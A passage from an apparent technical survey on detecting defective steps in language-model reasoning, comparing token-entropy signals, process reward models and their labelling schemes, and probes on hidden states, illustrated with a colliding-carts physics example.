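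*FoE* located each error at its first appearance in reasoning paths by Qwen3-8B and measured the entropy over a window of 15 tokens. Errors that did not stem from an earlier error were most frequent where the entropy and its variance were both high. Neither measure was enough alone, because high entropy can come from harmless alternatives and high variance from a valid change of direction. These results support a link between entropy and where errors occur, but they don't show how many sound steps also have high entropy and variance.

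Ding and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Their program finds the entropy peak in a response, searches up to five tokens back for the largest rise in entropy, moves to the nearest punctuation mark or line break before that rise, and has the generator rewrite everything from there. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 77.6% with this revision, compared with 74.2% when the rewrite started from the peak itself, 75.2% from a random position near the peak, and 73.2% from a random punctuation mark or line break anywhere in the response.

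Using entropy to choose where to restart therefore helps, but a useful restart point isn't necessarily where the error is. A rewrite can also remove the error by starting well before it or by trying another method. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they had no labels for first errors and so can't claim to have located any. The 2.4-point advantage over a random nearby position is also uncertain, because the standard deviation over three runs was 1.6 points.

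These studies give fairly reliable evidence that entropy predicts wrong answers in mathematics, but only weak evidence that it locates the defective step. Consistent with this, *MedEvo* uses high entropy as a hint about which part of a failed path to examine, and a separate auditor then reads the reasoning to find the error.

### Harmless turning points and confident errors

Any score of this kind can fail systematically in two ways. The generator may assign low probability to the wording of a sound step, or high probability to a false step. The table shows both cases, using invented probabilities and treating each word as one token. In this example, S4 starts with "Therefore".

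| S4 (sound) | Probability | Entropy | S3 (defective) | Probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 0.30 | 1.37 | "Kinetic" | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| "speed" | 0.95 | 0.20 | "energy" | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| "is" | 0.98 | 0.10 | "is" | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| "6/3" | 0.98 | 0.10 | "conserved" | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| "=" | 0.99 | 0.06 | "in" | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| "2" | 0.99 | 0.06 | "every" | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| "m/s" | 0.99 | 0.06 | "collision" | 0.99 | 0.06 |
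| **Mean** | | 0.28 | | | 0.12 |
| **Peak** | | 1.37 | | | 0.20 |

At the start of S4, the generator assigns a probability of 0.30 each to "Therefore" and "So", and 0.20 each to "Thus" and to starting directly with "Speed". All four lead to the same calculation, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the result. In S3, every word is the expected one. Both scores therefore rate S4, the sound step, as more anomalous than S3, the defective one, and any threshold on either score that flags S3 also flags S4.

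Connecting words often have high entropy. In Guan and colleagues' data, the most frequent complete words among the tokens that contributed most to total entropy were transitions such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". *GlimpRouter* (2026) treats high entropy on a step's first token as a sign that the step is difficult, which is more defensible than treating it as a sign of error.

Such words may also explain why entropy can predict whether the answer is correct and still flag the wrong step. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found "wait" and "alternatively" more often in paths that ended in a wrong answer, and interprets them as attempts to correct an error. If the generator corrected S3 in a step that began with "Wait", and that word had high entropy, the monitor would flag the correction and miss the error in S3.

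He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, give a mathematical account of what a high value can mean. They show that the information a token carries about the final reward can't, on average, exceed the token's entropy:

$$I(\text{token};\ \text{reward} \mid \text{text so far}) \le H .$$

High entropy therefore marks a place where the choice of token could affect the result. The choice may still not matter, as between "Therefore" and "So", and even when it does, the generator may have chosen correctly. Low entropy limits how much information a token can give about the result, but the sentence can still be false.

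One remedy is to score only the words that carry the claim, though a fixed list of connecting words to exclude won't catch everything. *ARES* (2025) reports that punctuation and function words cause many single-token spikes, while "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even at an important change of direction. It found that averaging over a short window of tokens identified the tokens that matter to the reasoning better than single values did, but windows of 16 to 32 tokens diluted the signal.

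No filter helps with confident errors, because they produce no anomaly to find. Ding and colleagues inspected the problems that their program still got wrong and classed a third of them, or 7.6% of all problems, as confident errors without a noticeable entropy spike. This count includes only problems with wrong final answers and excludes errors like S3 in paths that end correctly, so it doesn't estimate how many defective steps a monitor would miss. The remaining failures did have a spike, but nobody checked whether it was at the error.

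Steps that follow from an error can look just as normal. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that after an error, the model usually continued with locally coherent reasoning that was consistent with the false premise. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes more generally that low entropy can come from justified confidence or from committing too early to a wrong approach. High entropy can likewise come from productive exploration or from confusion.

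Zhu, Wu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can make a model excessively deterministic. A threshold fitted to the generator before this training would then flag fewer steps, even if the errors remained.

Token probabilities show no anomaly at S3, but the monitor can still catch the error if it also has the physics rule about colliding bodies. Both checks would miss a false statement that no rule covers and to which the generator assigns high probability.

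### Access to the probabilities

A monitor can use only the token-level data that the generator's operator makes available. A logit is the raw score a model computes for a token before turning the scores into probabilities.

| Available data | Scores |
|---|---|
| Logits for the whole vocabulary | Exact entropy, KL and other divergences, and everything below |
| Probabilities of the top few tokens | Top probability, gap between the top two, approximate entropy |
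| Probability of the chosen token only | Surprisal, perplexity |
| Text only | No direct scores |

Storing the full logits for a path of 1,000 tokens takes 300 MB, assuming a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per number. But a monitor can calculate the entropy at each token and then discard the logits. To compare consecutive steps, as Freja and colleagues do, it only needs to keep the average distributions for the current and previous steps. To compare each step with the final one, it has to wait until the generator has finished.

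A monitor can also estimate entropy from the top 20 probabilities, and the error depends on how much probability lies outside them. With a vocabulary of 150,000, the omitted tokens can add at most about 0.02 nats if they hold 0.1% of the probability, and up to 1.4 nats if they hold 10%. The estimate is therefore least reliable where the generator is most uncertain, but the monitor can detect these cases from the missing probability.

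The simpler scores may not be good substitutes. Ding and colleagues got 70.6% accuracy on MATH-500 when they chose where to rewrite by the top probability, and 71.8% when they used the gap between the top two. Without the extra rewrite, they got 72.6%.

Freja and colleagues say that closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini provide only text. But some commercial services have returned the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens, so it is worth checking what each service offers. With an open model, a monitor can use all the logits and also run a classifier on the model's hidden states.

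If only the text is available, a second model can read it and assign a probability to each token. These probabilities measure how predictable the text is to the second model, and style affects them. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that three models of about 8 billion parameters all predicted steps written by language models better than steps written by people, and changing the style of the human steps didn't close the gap. An unusual but correct argument could therefore look anomalous. The near-chance result from Wei and colleagues also came from models reading text they hadn't written.

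If the service allows it, a monitor could also sample the step several times from the same starting point and compare the claims. Zhu, Wu and colleagues describe an existing measure called semantic entropy, which groups outputs with the same meaning before calculating the spread. For S4, "Therefore", "So" and "Thus" would fall into one group, so the harmless uncertainty would disappear. Generating and comparing the extra samples takes far more compute than reading stored probabilities, so a lightweight monitor could do it only for a few suspicious steps. It also wouldn't expose a consistent error. If 20 samples of S3 all contained the false claim that every collision conserves kinetic energy, the semantic entropy would be zero.

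## Training a small evaluator that reads the text

A trained evaluator reads the question and the reasoning steps, then scores each step based on patterns learned from its training examples. It doesn't need token probabilities or a written rulebook when it runs. Most such evaluators are called process reward models (PRMs) because they are also used to reward a generator during training. PRMs have similar designs and differ mainly in where their training labels come from.

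### One score per step

The input to a PRM is the question followed by the steps, with a marker after each step. For every token, a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that depends on that token and everything before it. A PRM passes the hidden state at each marker through a small added network, which turns it into a score between 0 and 1. The score for S3 therefore depends on the question, S1, S2 and S3, but not on later steps. One pass over the text gives all six scores.

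Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use a typical design in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. The marker is a special token, and the added network has two layers and two outputs, which are converted into the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect". They adapt the underlying model with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Let $r_t$ be the score for step $t$, and let $c_t$ be 1 if the step is sound and 0 if it is defective. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss:

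$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \left[\, c_t \ln r_t + (1-c_t)\ln(1-r_t) \,\right]$$

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the step is sound and 2.30 if it is defective, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. A monitor then flags every step that scores below a threshold.

If the labels record only the first error, the sum stops at that step, which is S1 in the carts path. The PRM is then not trained on steps that follow an error, so its scores for those steps are hard to interpret.

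### Evaluators that write a critique first

Other evaluators write an explanation of each step and then a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". Developers train them on example critiques in the same way as any text-writing model.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists results for both kinds of evaluator at 7 billion parameters on PRMBench, a benchmark with step labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which only gives scores, flagged 30.7% of the defective steps and fewer than 5% of the sound ones. ThinkPRM-7B, which writes critiques, flagged 50.9% of the defective steps and 16.7% of the sound ones. GenPRM-7B, which also writes critiques, flagged 73.9% and 47.8%. The two models that write critiques caught more errors mainly because they were more likely to flag any step, sound or defective, and neither beat the Qwen model on the benchmark's overall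 score.

Critiques also take more computation. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter generator writes a path of 1,000 tokens in 20 steps. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter PRM needs about a tenth of the generator's computation to read the path. A critique of 100 tokens per step adds 2,000 tokens and raises that to about three tenths. The delay grows more, because a model can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time. But a critique gives the user a reason to check, so it makes sense to write one only for steps already flagged by an evaluator that needs less computation.

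### Steps marked by people

The first large set of step labels was PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. Annotators marked about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems as good, neutral or bad. These labels record whether a careful reader accepts each step, which is close to what a monitor needs.

Such labels are expensive, and PRM800K covers only mathematics. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, add that annotators qualified by agreeing with reference labels more than 75% of the time, and infer that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. That is a worst case, since most annotators presumably did better than the minimum.

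### Monte Carlo labels

Monte Carlo labelling uses sampling instead of an annotator. A program cuts the reasoning path after a step, has a generator write several continuations, and compares their final answers with the known correct answer. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the program cuts the carts path after S3 and samples eight continuations. Five use momentum instead of S3 and reach 2 m/s and 3 J. The other three rely on S3 and conclude that no energy is lost. S3 then gets a soft label of 5/8 = 0.625 and a hard label of 1, although it is false.

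A wrong step is scored the same way when later steps correct it. If S2 had given the momentum as 5 kg m/s, five of the eight continuations might have begun with "Wait, 2 × 3 is 6" and gone on to the right answer. S2 would again receive a score of 0.625 and be hard-labeled as sound.

The label therefore measures a step's utility, meaning whether the answer can still be reached from it, rather than its validity. The label also depends on which generator continues the path, since one that is better at spotting errors gives the same false step a higher label. More training doesn't help, because the cross-entropy loss for a soft label of 0.625 is lowest when the evaluator's score is exactly 0.625.

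Hard labels are even more lenient. If the generator recovers from an error only 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds and the flawed step gets a label of 1. The opposite mistake occurs on difficult problems, where a sound first step gets a label of 0 if all eight continuations fail later. Soft labels are noisy at this sample size, since the chance of five successes in eight is about 8% whether the true success rate is 0.35 or 0.85.

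*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with human marks on a test portion of PRM800K. Across seven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the labels matched the human marks on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. According to Agrawal and colleagues' count, 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, so labeling every step correct would match the human marks more often on a sample with that proportion, though the proportion in the test portion may differ.

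Xie and colleagues repair the labels in two stages. First, a language model reads each successful continuation and checks whether it explicitly corrects the step in question. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the momentum example, all five successes would become failures and the label would fall to 0. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the human marks rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%. But this repair does not fix the label for S3, because the successful continuations ignore the step without correcting it.

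In the second stage, after a first round of training, the program replaces a label with the evaluator's score wherever the two differ by more than a set amount, then trains the evaluator again. This can correct low labels on sound steps that were marked down because the generator failed later. It could also replace correct labels, since an evaluator that is too lenient would overwrite the label of a plausible error with its own high score.

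They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 128,000 paths containing about a million steps. Labeling those steps took about eight million continuations. The PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with the raw labels, 44.3 after the first repair and 57.4 after both. ProcessBench's F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracy in locating the first error in flawed solutions and the accuracy in passing error-free solutions.

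### Labels from solvers and planners

*VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) describes how FoVer (Kamoi et al., 2025) uses formal tools to label reasoning steps without an answer key. A language model writes reasoning for tasks in formal logic and theorem proving. The solver Z3 checks the logic steps, the proof assistant Isabelle checks the proofs, and the results become training labels for a PRM. As in LeanPRM, the tools run before deployment, so the monitor needs only the small evaluator. Because the tasks are already suited to these tools, this approach also avoids much of the difficulty of translating everyday text into a form they can check.

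FoVer's evaluators improved at judging reasoning that the tools couldn't check, including competition mathematics, plain-language inference and general-knowledge questions. Rahman and Alsharari point out that the original work gives no theoretical explanation for this. Some transfer is plausible because the mistake in S1 has the same form in every subject, so an evaluator could learn it from logic puzzles. But an evaluator couldn't learn from logic puzzles that carts lose kinetic energy when they stick together, so judging S3 requires physics examples or knowledge already in the underlying model.

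Planning problems are another source of exact labels. The solution to each is a sequence of actions, such as moves that rearrange stacked blocks, and each action has preconditions. Pisano and Navigli wrote a program that samples actions, uses a planner to grade them, and turns each into a sentence. It produced 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems in eleven domains. The program ran on ordinary processors and did not sample from a language model.

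| Action | Reward | Valid move |
|---|---|---|
| Its preconditions don't hold | 0 | No |
| It makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 | Yes |
| The best plan from there has to go back to an earlier state | 0.5 | Yes |
| It works but isn't part of a shortest plan | 0.75 | Yes |
| It is part of a shortest plan | 1 | Yes |

Only the difference between 0 and 0.25 concerns validity. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a player can legally push a box into a corner and make the puzzle unsolvable. A monitor that ignores the outcome should treat that move as sound, unless the text also includes a claim that the move leads to the goal. Anyone using this data for such a monitor should therefore merge the upper four levels.

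Adding the planning data to PRM800K and to Math-Shepherd, a public set of Monte Carlo labels, improved the resulting PRMs, especially outside mathematics. Pisano and Navigli also found that predicting the reward as a number worked better than sorting steps into classes. It is unclear how much of the benefit would remain after merging the levels.

Similar checks are possible in other domains when the reasoning follows a fixed format. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, taught generators to analyse chess positions in such a format, so that a program could extract each claim about a capture or a win rate and check it against the rules or a chess engine. They used the results to reward the generator, and a developer could also use such results to label steps for an evaluator.

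Their results also show why a correct move is a poor substitute for such labels. Training on the final move alone raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 21.2% to 53.4%, while the average error in its claimed win rates grew from 0.31 to 0.45. With rewards for the claims as well, accuracy was 53.6% and the error was 0.22.

### Sound proofs and corrupted copies

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, create the errors themselves, so they know where each one is:

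1. A program builds a chain of reasoning from rule templates, and a prover verifies every step.
2. The program picks one step and inserts an error that fits its template, such as a false conclusion or a rule applied backwards.
3. It recomputes all later steps as if the corrupted step were true.
4. It checks the error. If the false conclusion turns out to follow from the earlier steps after all, the program discards the example. For a backwards rule, it checks the direction of the rule instead.
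5. A language model writes out both versions in ordinary language, with the same names and background.

If the original chain consisted of the sound steps from the carts path, the program might change the momentum in S2 to 5 kg m/s and recompute the speed and energies from that value. Any errors after S2 would then be inherited from it. Human labels often don't separate inherited errors from the original one. The special check for backwards rules keeps examples like S1, which a test of the conclusion alone would discard.

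Chi and Wang trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter evaluators on this data and used them to pick the best of eight solutions to logical reasoning tasks. The average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 with Qwen-2.5-7B. The gains over the best alternative evaluator from the same family were only 0.016 and 0.005. Transfer to mathematics was weak, though it improved with more data. The Llama evaluator's F1 on ProcessBench was 4.1 before training, 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. The templates also cover only some of the mistakes that real generators make.

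### Training without step labels

Two recent methods need no step labels for training. The first, by Jia and colleagues, uses only whether the final answer is right. The evaluator estimates the probability $p_t$ that the path contains an error by step $t$, and the program combines these estimates into one for the whole path:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

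Training compares $\hat{p}$ with a target of 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Steps with higher error estimates get larger weights, on the idea that a single faulty step can make the whole chain fail. For three steps with estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, $\hat{p}$ is 0.52 if $\alpha = 1$ and 0.87 if $\alpha = 0.2$.

The weighted sum gives every step some influence, which prevents the evaluator from relying only on the last estimate. Jia and colleagues tried the simpler method of taking the highest estimate, 0.9, but the evaluator learned to judge only the complete path. The last estimate covers the whole text, so the evaluator could predict the answer from it without using the earlier ones.

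This avoids the computation for Monte Carlo sampling but still depends on the answer. The carts path has the right answer, so training would push the error estimates for S1 and S3 towards zero. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that right answers with flawed reasoning break their assumption. They also chose $\alpha$ using the human labels in one part of ProcessBench, so the method still relied on some step labels.

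Another of their experiments is more useful for a monitor. They reduced the human step labels in PRM800K to one label per solution, indicating whether it contains any error, and trained a 4-billion-parameter evaluator using only these labels. With a well-chosen $\alpha$, it performed almost as well as an evaluator trained on every step label. Annotators may therefore provide most of the information needed just by judging whether each solution contains a mistake, without an answer key.

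Gadetsky and colleagues locate the first error without using step labels or answers. For each candidate position, they insert "+" after every earlier step and "−" after the supposed error, then multiply the probabilities that a language model gives these marks. Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.7 after S1 and 0.95 after S2, and "−" a probability of 0.8 after S3. Placing the first error at S3 then scores 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.53, while placing it at S1 scores 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The method would choose S3 and miss the error in S1.

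To make the scores more reliable, they put several marked paths into one prompt, so that the earlier paths served as examples for the later ones. The score could then become very high if every path had its error in the same place, so they added a correction. They then trained a PRM to choose the positions with high joint scores. This took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for ordinary training with labels.

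The resulting 14-billion-parameter evaluator had an average F1 of 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the same underlying model scoring each path separately. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may lag behind the best supervised PRMs at locating errors. Its labels come from the underlying model's own plausibility estimates, so training is unlikely to correct that model's errors about physics. If the generator comes from the same model family, the evaluator may well make the same mistakes.

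### Gains by model size and data

| Study | Evaluator | Training data | F1 on ProcessBench | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 7B | 128,000 paths, repaired Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 → 57.4 | Same model, raw labels |
| Jia and colleagues | 3B | Math-Shepherd paths, final answers only | 30.9 → 37.6 | Best rival method |
| Jia and colleagues | 7B | Same | 38.1 → 40.2 | Best rival method |
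| Gadetsky and colleagues | 14B | PRM800K paths, no labels | 37.2 → 48.4 | Same model as a judge |
| Chi and Wang | 8B | 20,000 synthetic examples | 4.1 → 19.2 | Untrained model |

The starting points differ, so the gains can't be compared between rows. None of these evaluators matches Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 2025, which scores 73.5. Its developers used 1.5 million training examples and had a language model double-check the Monte Carlo labels. It isn't clear whether the amount of data or the second check made more difference. All the evaluators in the table build on models released in 2024, and newer models might do better with the same labels.

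A PRM's accuracy at picking the best of several answers, which studies often report, is a poor guide to how well it finds errors. Gadetsky and colleagues had nine supervised PRMs and their own each choose among eight solutions per problem, and the average accuracies all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%. On ProcessBench, the F1 scores of PRMs in this group range from 26.6 to 73.5.

### Why evaluators pass too many bad steps

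Most steps are correct even in failed solutions, because a single error is enough to spoil a solution. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. These figures are consistent, since six independent steps that are each correct with probability 0.731 are all correct only 15% of the time.

Training on such data makes an evaluator lenient. If it learned only the proportion of steps labelled sound, it would minimise the cross-entropy loss by scoring every step 0.731, and a threshold of 0.5 would pass them all. Raising the threshold solves that part of the problem, but it doesn't help with a fluent, plausible error that scores higher than many sound steps. Agrawal and colleagues argue that ordinary training leaves many such errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the strongest PRM in the ProcessBench results above, missed 69.3% of the defective steps in PRMBench.

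Their remedy, PRISM, starts from that model and trains it on pairs. Each pair has the same question and earlier steps, followed by a sound next step in one version and a defective one in the other. If these score $r^+$ and $r^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\ln \sigma(r^+ - r^-), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

which falls as the gap between the scores grows. Every pair contains one step of each kind, so the imbalance disappears.

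PRM800K provided about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues increased the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as defective next steps. They trained on 132,000 of these, from easy to hard, after discarding pairs in which the existing evaluator preferred the wrong step. They considered the discarded pairs too difficult to learn from reliably, but these pairs must include some of the errors that the evaluator fails to detect.

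On PRMBench, PRISM cut the share of missed defects from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. Ordinary cross-entropy training on a set of the same size reduced the misses only to 67.0%, so the extra data can't explain most of the improvement. PRISM also had a better trade-off than the original evaluator across a range of thresholds, so the improvement didn't come only from being stricter.

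The terms in the paper need care, because Agrawal and colleagues treat a sound step as the positive case. Their "false positive" is a missed defect, and their "precision", which rose from 89.4% to 91.9%, is the share of accepted steps that are sound. Their rates imply that about 14% of the steps in PRMBench are defective. For 1,000 such steps, the change looks like this to someone reading the flags:

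| | Defects flagged | Sound steps flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluator | 43 of 140 | 37 of 860 | 54% |
| PRISM | 74 of 140 | 109 of 860 | 40% |

PRISM finds 31 more defects and raises 72 more false alarms. Agrawal and colleagues consider this worthwhile because they mainly use the evaluator to select among many candidate solutions, where wrongly rejecting a sound one only means sampling another. A monitor that checks a single path has no other candidates, and a person may have to review every flag. PRISM made little difference on ProcessBench, which also penalises false alarms. F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on the grade-school part and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench.

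The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so it treats 0.85 and 0.80 the same as 0.15 and 0.10. That is harmless when comparing candidates, but a monitor compares each score with a fixed threshold. The method also borrows later steps as defective examples, and these steps are often true. After S2, it could use S6, "3 J is lost", as a defective next step because nothing yet supports it. An evaluator trained on many such examples may flag a generator that merely skips routine work, which could explain some of the false alarms.

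### A recipe that never consults the final answer

These studies suggest the following way to train a small evaluator for step defects, though none of them has tested the whole combination.

1. Start with an open model of 3 to 8 billion parameters, put a marker after each step and add a small scoring network. One pass then scores the whole path, and evaluators of this size already reach the best results above.
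2. Give the network two outputs, one for whether the step's claims are true and one for whether its inference is valid. Separate outputs tell the user which kind of defect to look for.
3. Generate logic examples with a prover, as sound chains and corrupted copies, and include rules applied backwards. The prover knows where the error is without an answer key. Because the two copies share their topic and vocabulary, the evaluator can't use either as a clue.
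4. For errors like S3, insert false domain rules into paths that experts have approved. Put some of them where no later step uses them, so that the training data contains many right answers with defective steps.
5. Have experts mark steps from the actual generator, without telling them whether its final answer was right. Artificial errors cover only the mistakes that someone thought of. If the budget is too small for step labels, ask whether each solution contains any error and use Jia and colleagues' weighted sum.
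6. Leave out Monte Carlo labels and labels based on final answers, since both would teach the evaluator to accept S3. From planning data, keep only the distinction between valid and invalid moves.
7. Exclude steps that merely inherit an earlier error from the loss. Marking them as defective would penalise valid inferences, and marking them as sound would endorse false statements.
8. Use cross-entropy on all remaining steps and add the pairwise loss for the matched pairs. The pairs teach the evaluator to recognise plausible errors, while cross-entropy keeps the scores at a level that a threshold can use.
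9. Show the evaluator sound and defective steps equally often, then adjust its scores on a separate set with the natural mix. If one step in twenty is defective in use, a score of 0.5 from balanced training corresponds to a 5% chance of a defect, not 50%.
10. Keep some types of error out of the training data and test on them, because an evaluator may simply memorise the templates.

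## Training a probe on the model's internal states

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states that the generator has already computed, one per layer for each token, to choose the next token. A PRM instead reads the generator's text from the beginning and computes its own hidden state for every token. A 7-billion-parameter PRM performs about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, while the simplest probe needs about 8,000 for a whole step.

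Hidden states may also contain information that the text and the token probabilities lack. A generator could assign high probability to every token of S3 and still be in a different internal state from when it writes a true sentence.

### Building a probe

1. Save the generator's hidden state at the last token of each step. The carts path gives six of these states.
2. Label each step as sound or defective.
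3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. The generator stays "frozen", meaning that its own parameters don't change.
4. Test the classifier on new problems, and then on a subject that was absent from training. If S2 were in the training set and S5 in the test set, the classifier could benefit from recognising the carts problem.

If $h_t$ is the hidden state at the end of step $t$, the simplest probe estimates the probability of a defect as

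$$q_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b),$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each number in the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this probe has 4,097 parameters.

The storage required depends on how many internal states the probe reads. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, at two bytes per number, one state for each of 20 steps takes 164 kB. Storing the states from every layer for 1,000 tokens takes 262 MB, though a monitor can discard them after scoring each step. If only the text was saved, running the same generator over it recovers the states, but this requires a full forward pass over the text.

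### HSRM

In *HSRM* (short for "hidden-state reward model"), Li and Zhu (2026) trained a probe of 2 to 3 million parameters to choose the best of several solutions to a mathematics problem. The probe takes the final-layer state at the end of each step and reduces it to 256 numbers. A two-layer network then combines information across steps, and the probe averages the results into one score for the whole solution.

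To produce the training data, the generator wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and a program, backed up by a language model, checked only the final answers. Training used the same pairwise loss as PRISM, but each pair consisted of a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, so the probe couldn't reduce the loss just by learning which problems are hard.

Li and Zhu had the probe pick one of eight solutions and measured how often its choice had the right answer. They also tried simple scores based on token probability, entropy or length. The table gives the best simple score in each case. Choosing it after seeing the results favours the simple scores.

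| Benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B: simple score | Qwen3-1.7B: HSRM | Qwen3-14B: simple score | Qwen3-14B: HSRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.2% | 85.6% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| MATH-500 | 76.4% | 77.3% | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| AIME | 7.4% | 9.1% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 40.0% | 41.6% | 52.5% | 53.1% |

Across all four generator sizes, HSRM beat the best simple score by an average of 0.6 points. It matched or beat a text-reading evaluator with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 comparisons. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which used roughly 100,000 times as much computation per solution as HSRM, was only slightly better than HSRM on GSM8K but had a larger lead on the harder benchmarks, especially AIME.

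These results give little evidence about whether HSRM can flag defective steps, because it gives no step scores and Li and Zhu had no step labels to test it on. Accuracy at choosing solutions is also a poor guide to finding errors, as Gadetsky and colleagues showed in their comparison of nine PRMs. HSRM also gains little from the intermediate steps. On GSM8K with the smallest generator, its AUROC for separating right from wrong solutions to the same problem was 0.714 with the states from every step and 0.691 with only those from the last step. On MATH-500, most of the AUROCs without the long thinking mode were between 0.54 and 0.66.

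Training a probe on final answers also makes it worse at monitoring steps, as it did with Jia and colleagues' evaluator. In this example, it would make the probe score the carts path, including S1 and S3, higher than a solution whose only defect is a slip at the end, "9 − 6 = 4".

A more promising result comes from Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, where HSRM separated right from wrong solutions much better with the states after the thinking (AUROC 0.884) than with states from the whole text (0.672). Li and Zhu suggest that a state within the thinking can reflect the current attempt, which the generator may later correct. A step monitor needs that kind of local information, but step labels would be needed to confirm that the states contain it.

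### Uncertainty heads

An uncertainty head is a small module attached to a frozen generator. *Gaokerena* (2026), a paper on a family of Persian medical models, explains the original design. The head takes token probabilities and attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and estimates whether each factual claim is supported or invented. Training ignores punctuation and other tokens outside the claims, so the head doesn't learn from the connecting words that cause harmless entropy spikes.

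*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva et al., 2025) adapts this design to reasoning steps. Its heads have fewer than 10 million parameters. One version uses attention and token probabilities, and the other uses hidden states from every layer. A small network processes the tokens of a step, averages the results and outputs the probability that the step is correct.

The training data consisted of about 32,000 sampled solutions to 10,800 mathematics problems from PRM800K. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that generated the solutions labelled the steps, given the reference answer. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test steps, and its labels matched human labels on 87% to 99% of steps, depending on the dataset.

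The metric is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Flagging steps at random scores about the share of steps that are defective. The table averages the paper's results for Qwen3-8B over three mathematics sets, three planning sets and two question-answering sets. The head shown reads hidden states and was trained on labels from the generator itself.

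| Material | Random flagging | Perplexity | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Planning | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| General and science questions | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

On mathematics, the head performed about as well as a process reward model (PRM) roughly 750 times its size. It beat the PRM in other domains, although both had been trained on mathematics. It also did far better than perplexity. These results are the best evidence that hidden states can help to flag defective steps.

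The advantage is smaller for long reasoning. Ni and colleagues also trained heads on generators in thinking mode, treating each sentence as a step. For Qwen3-1.7B, the head averaged 0.447 over all eight sets, compared with 0.427 for the best PRM. For Qwen3-32B, the head averaged less than the best PRM, 0.585 against 0.613, and on GSM8K it scored 0.535 against the PRM's 0.930.

The head scored 500 solutions in 13 to 14 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. This is a smaller speedup than the difference in parameter counts would suggest. Training the head on hidden states took about 4 GPU-hours. Training it on attention maps took about 32, because extracting the maps rules out the fastest ways of computing attention.

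### The computation graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, examined how the parts of a generator influence each other while it writes a step. Their method works on Llama 3.1 8B as follows:

1. Replace one type of component in every layer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate it. At each token, only 128 of a transcoder's 131,072 features are active, and people can interpret some of them, such as one associated with multiplication.
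2. At the end of a step, trace which input tokens and features most influenced the prediction of the next token, and represent these influences as a graph.
3. Summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active, how strong they are and how densely they connect.
4. Train a classifier on these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

For the synthetic tasks, the researchers kept only labels on which a program and a language-model judge agreed. For GSM8K, they relied on the judge, which was given the correct final answer. They discarded every step after the first error. The false-alarm rate here is measured at the threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps.

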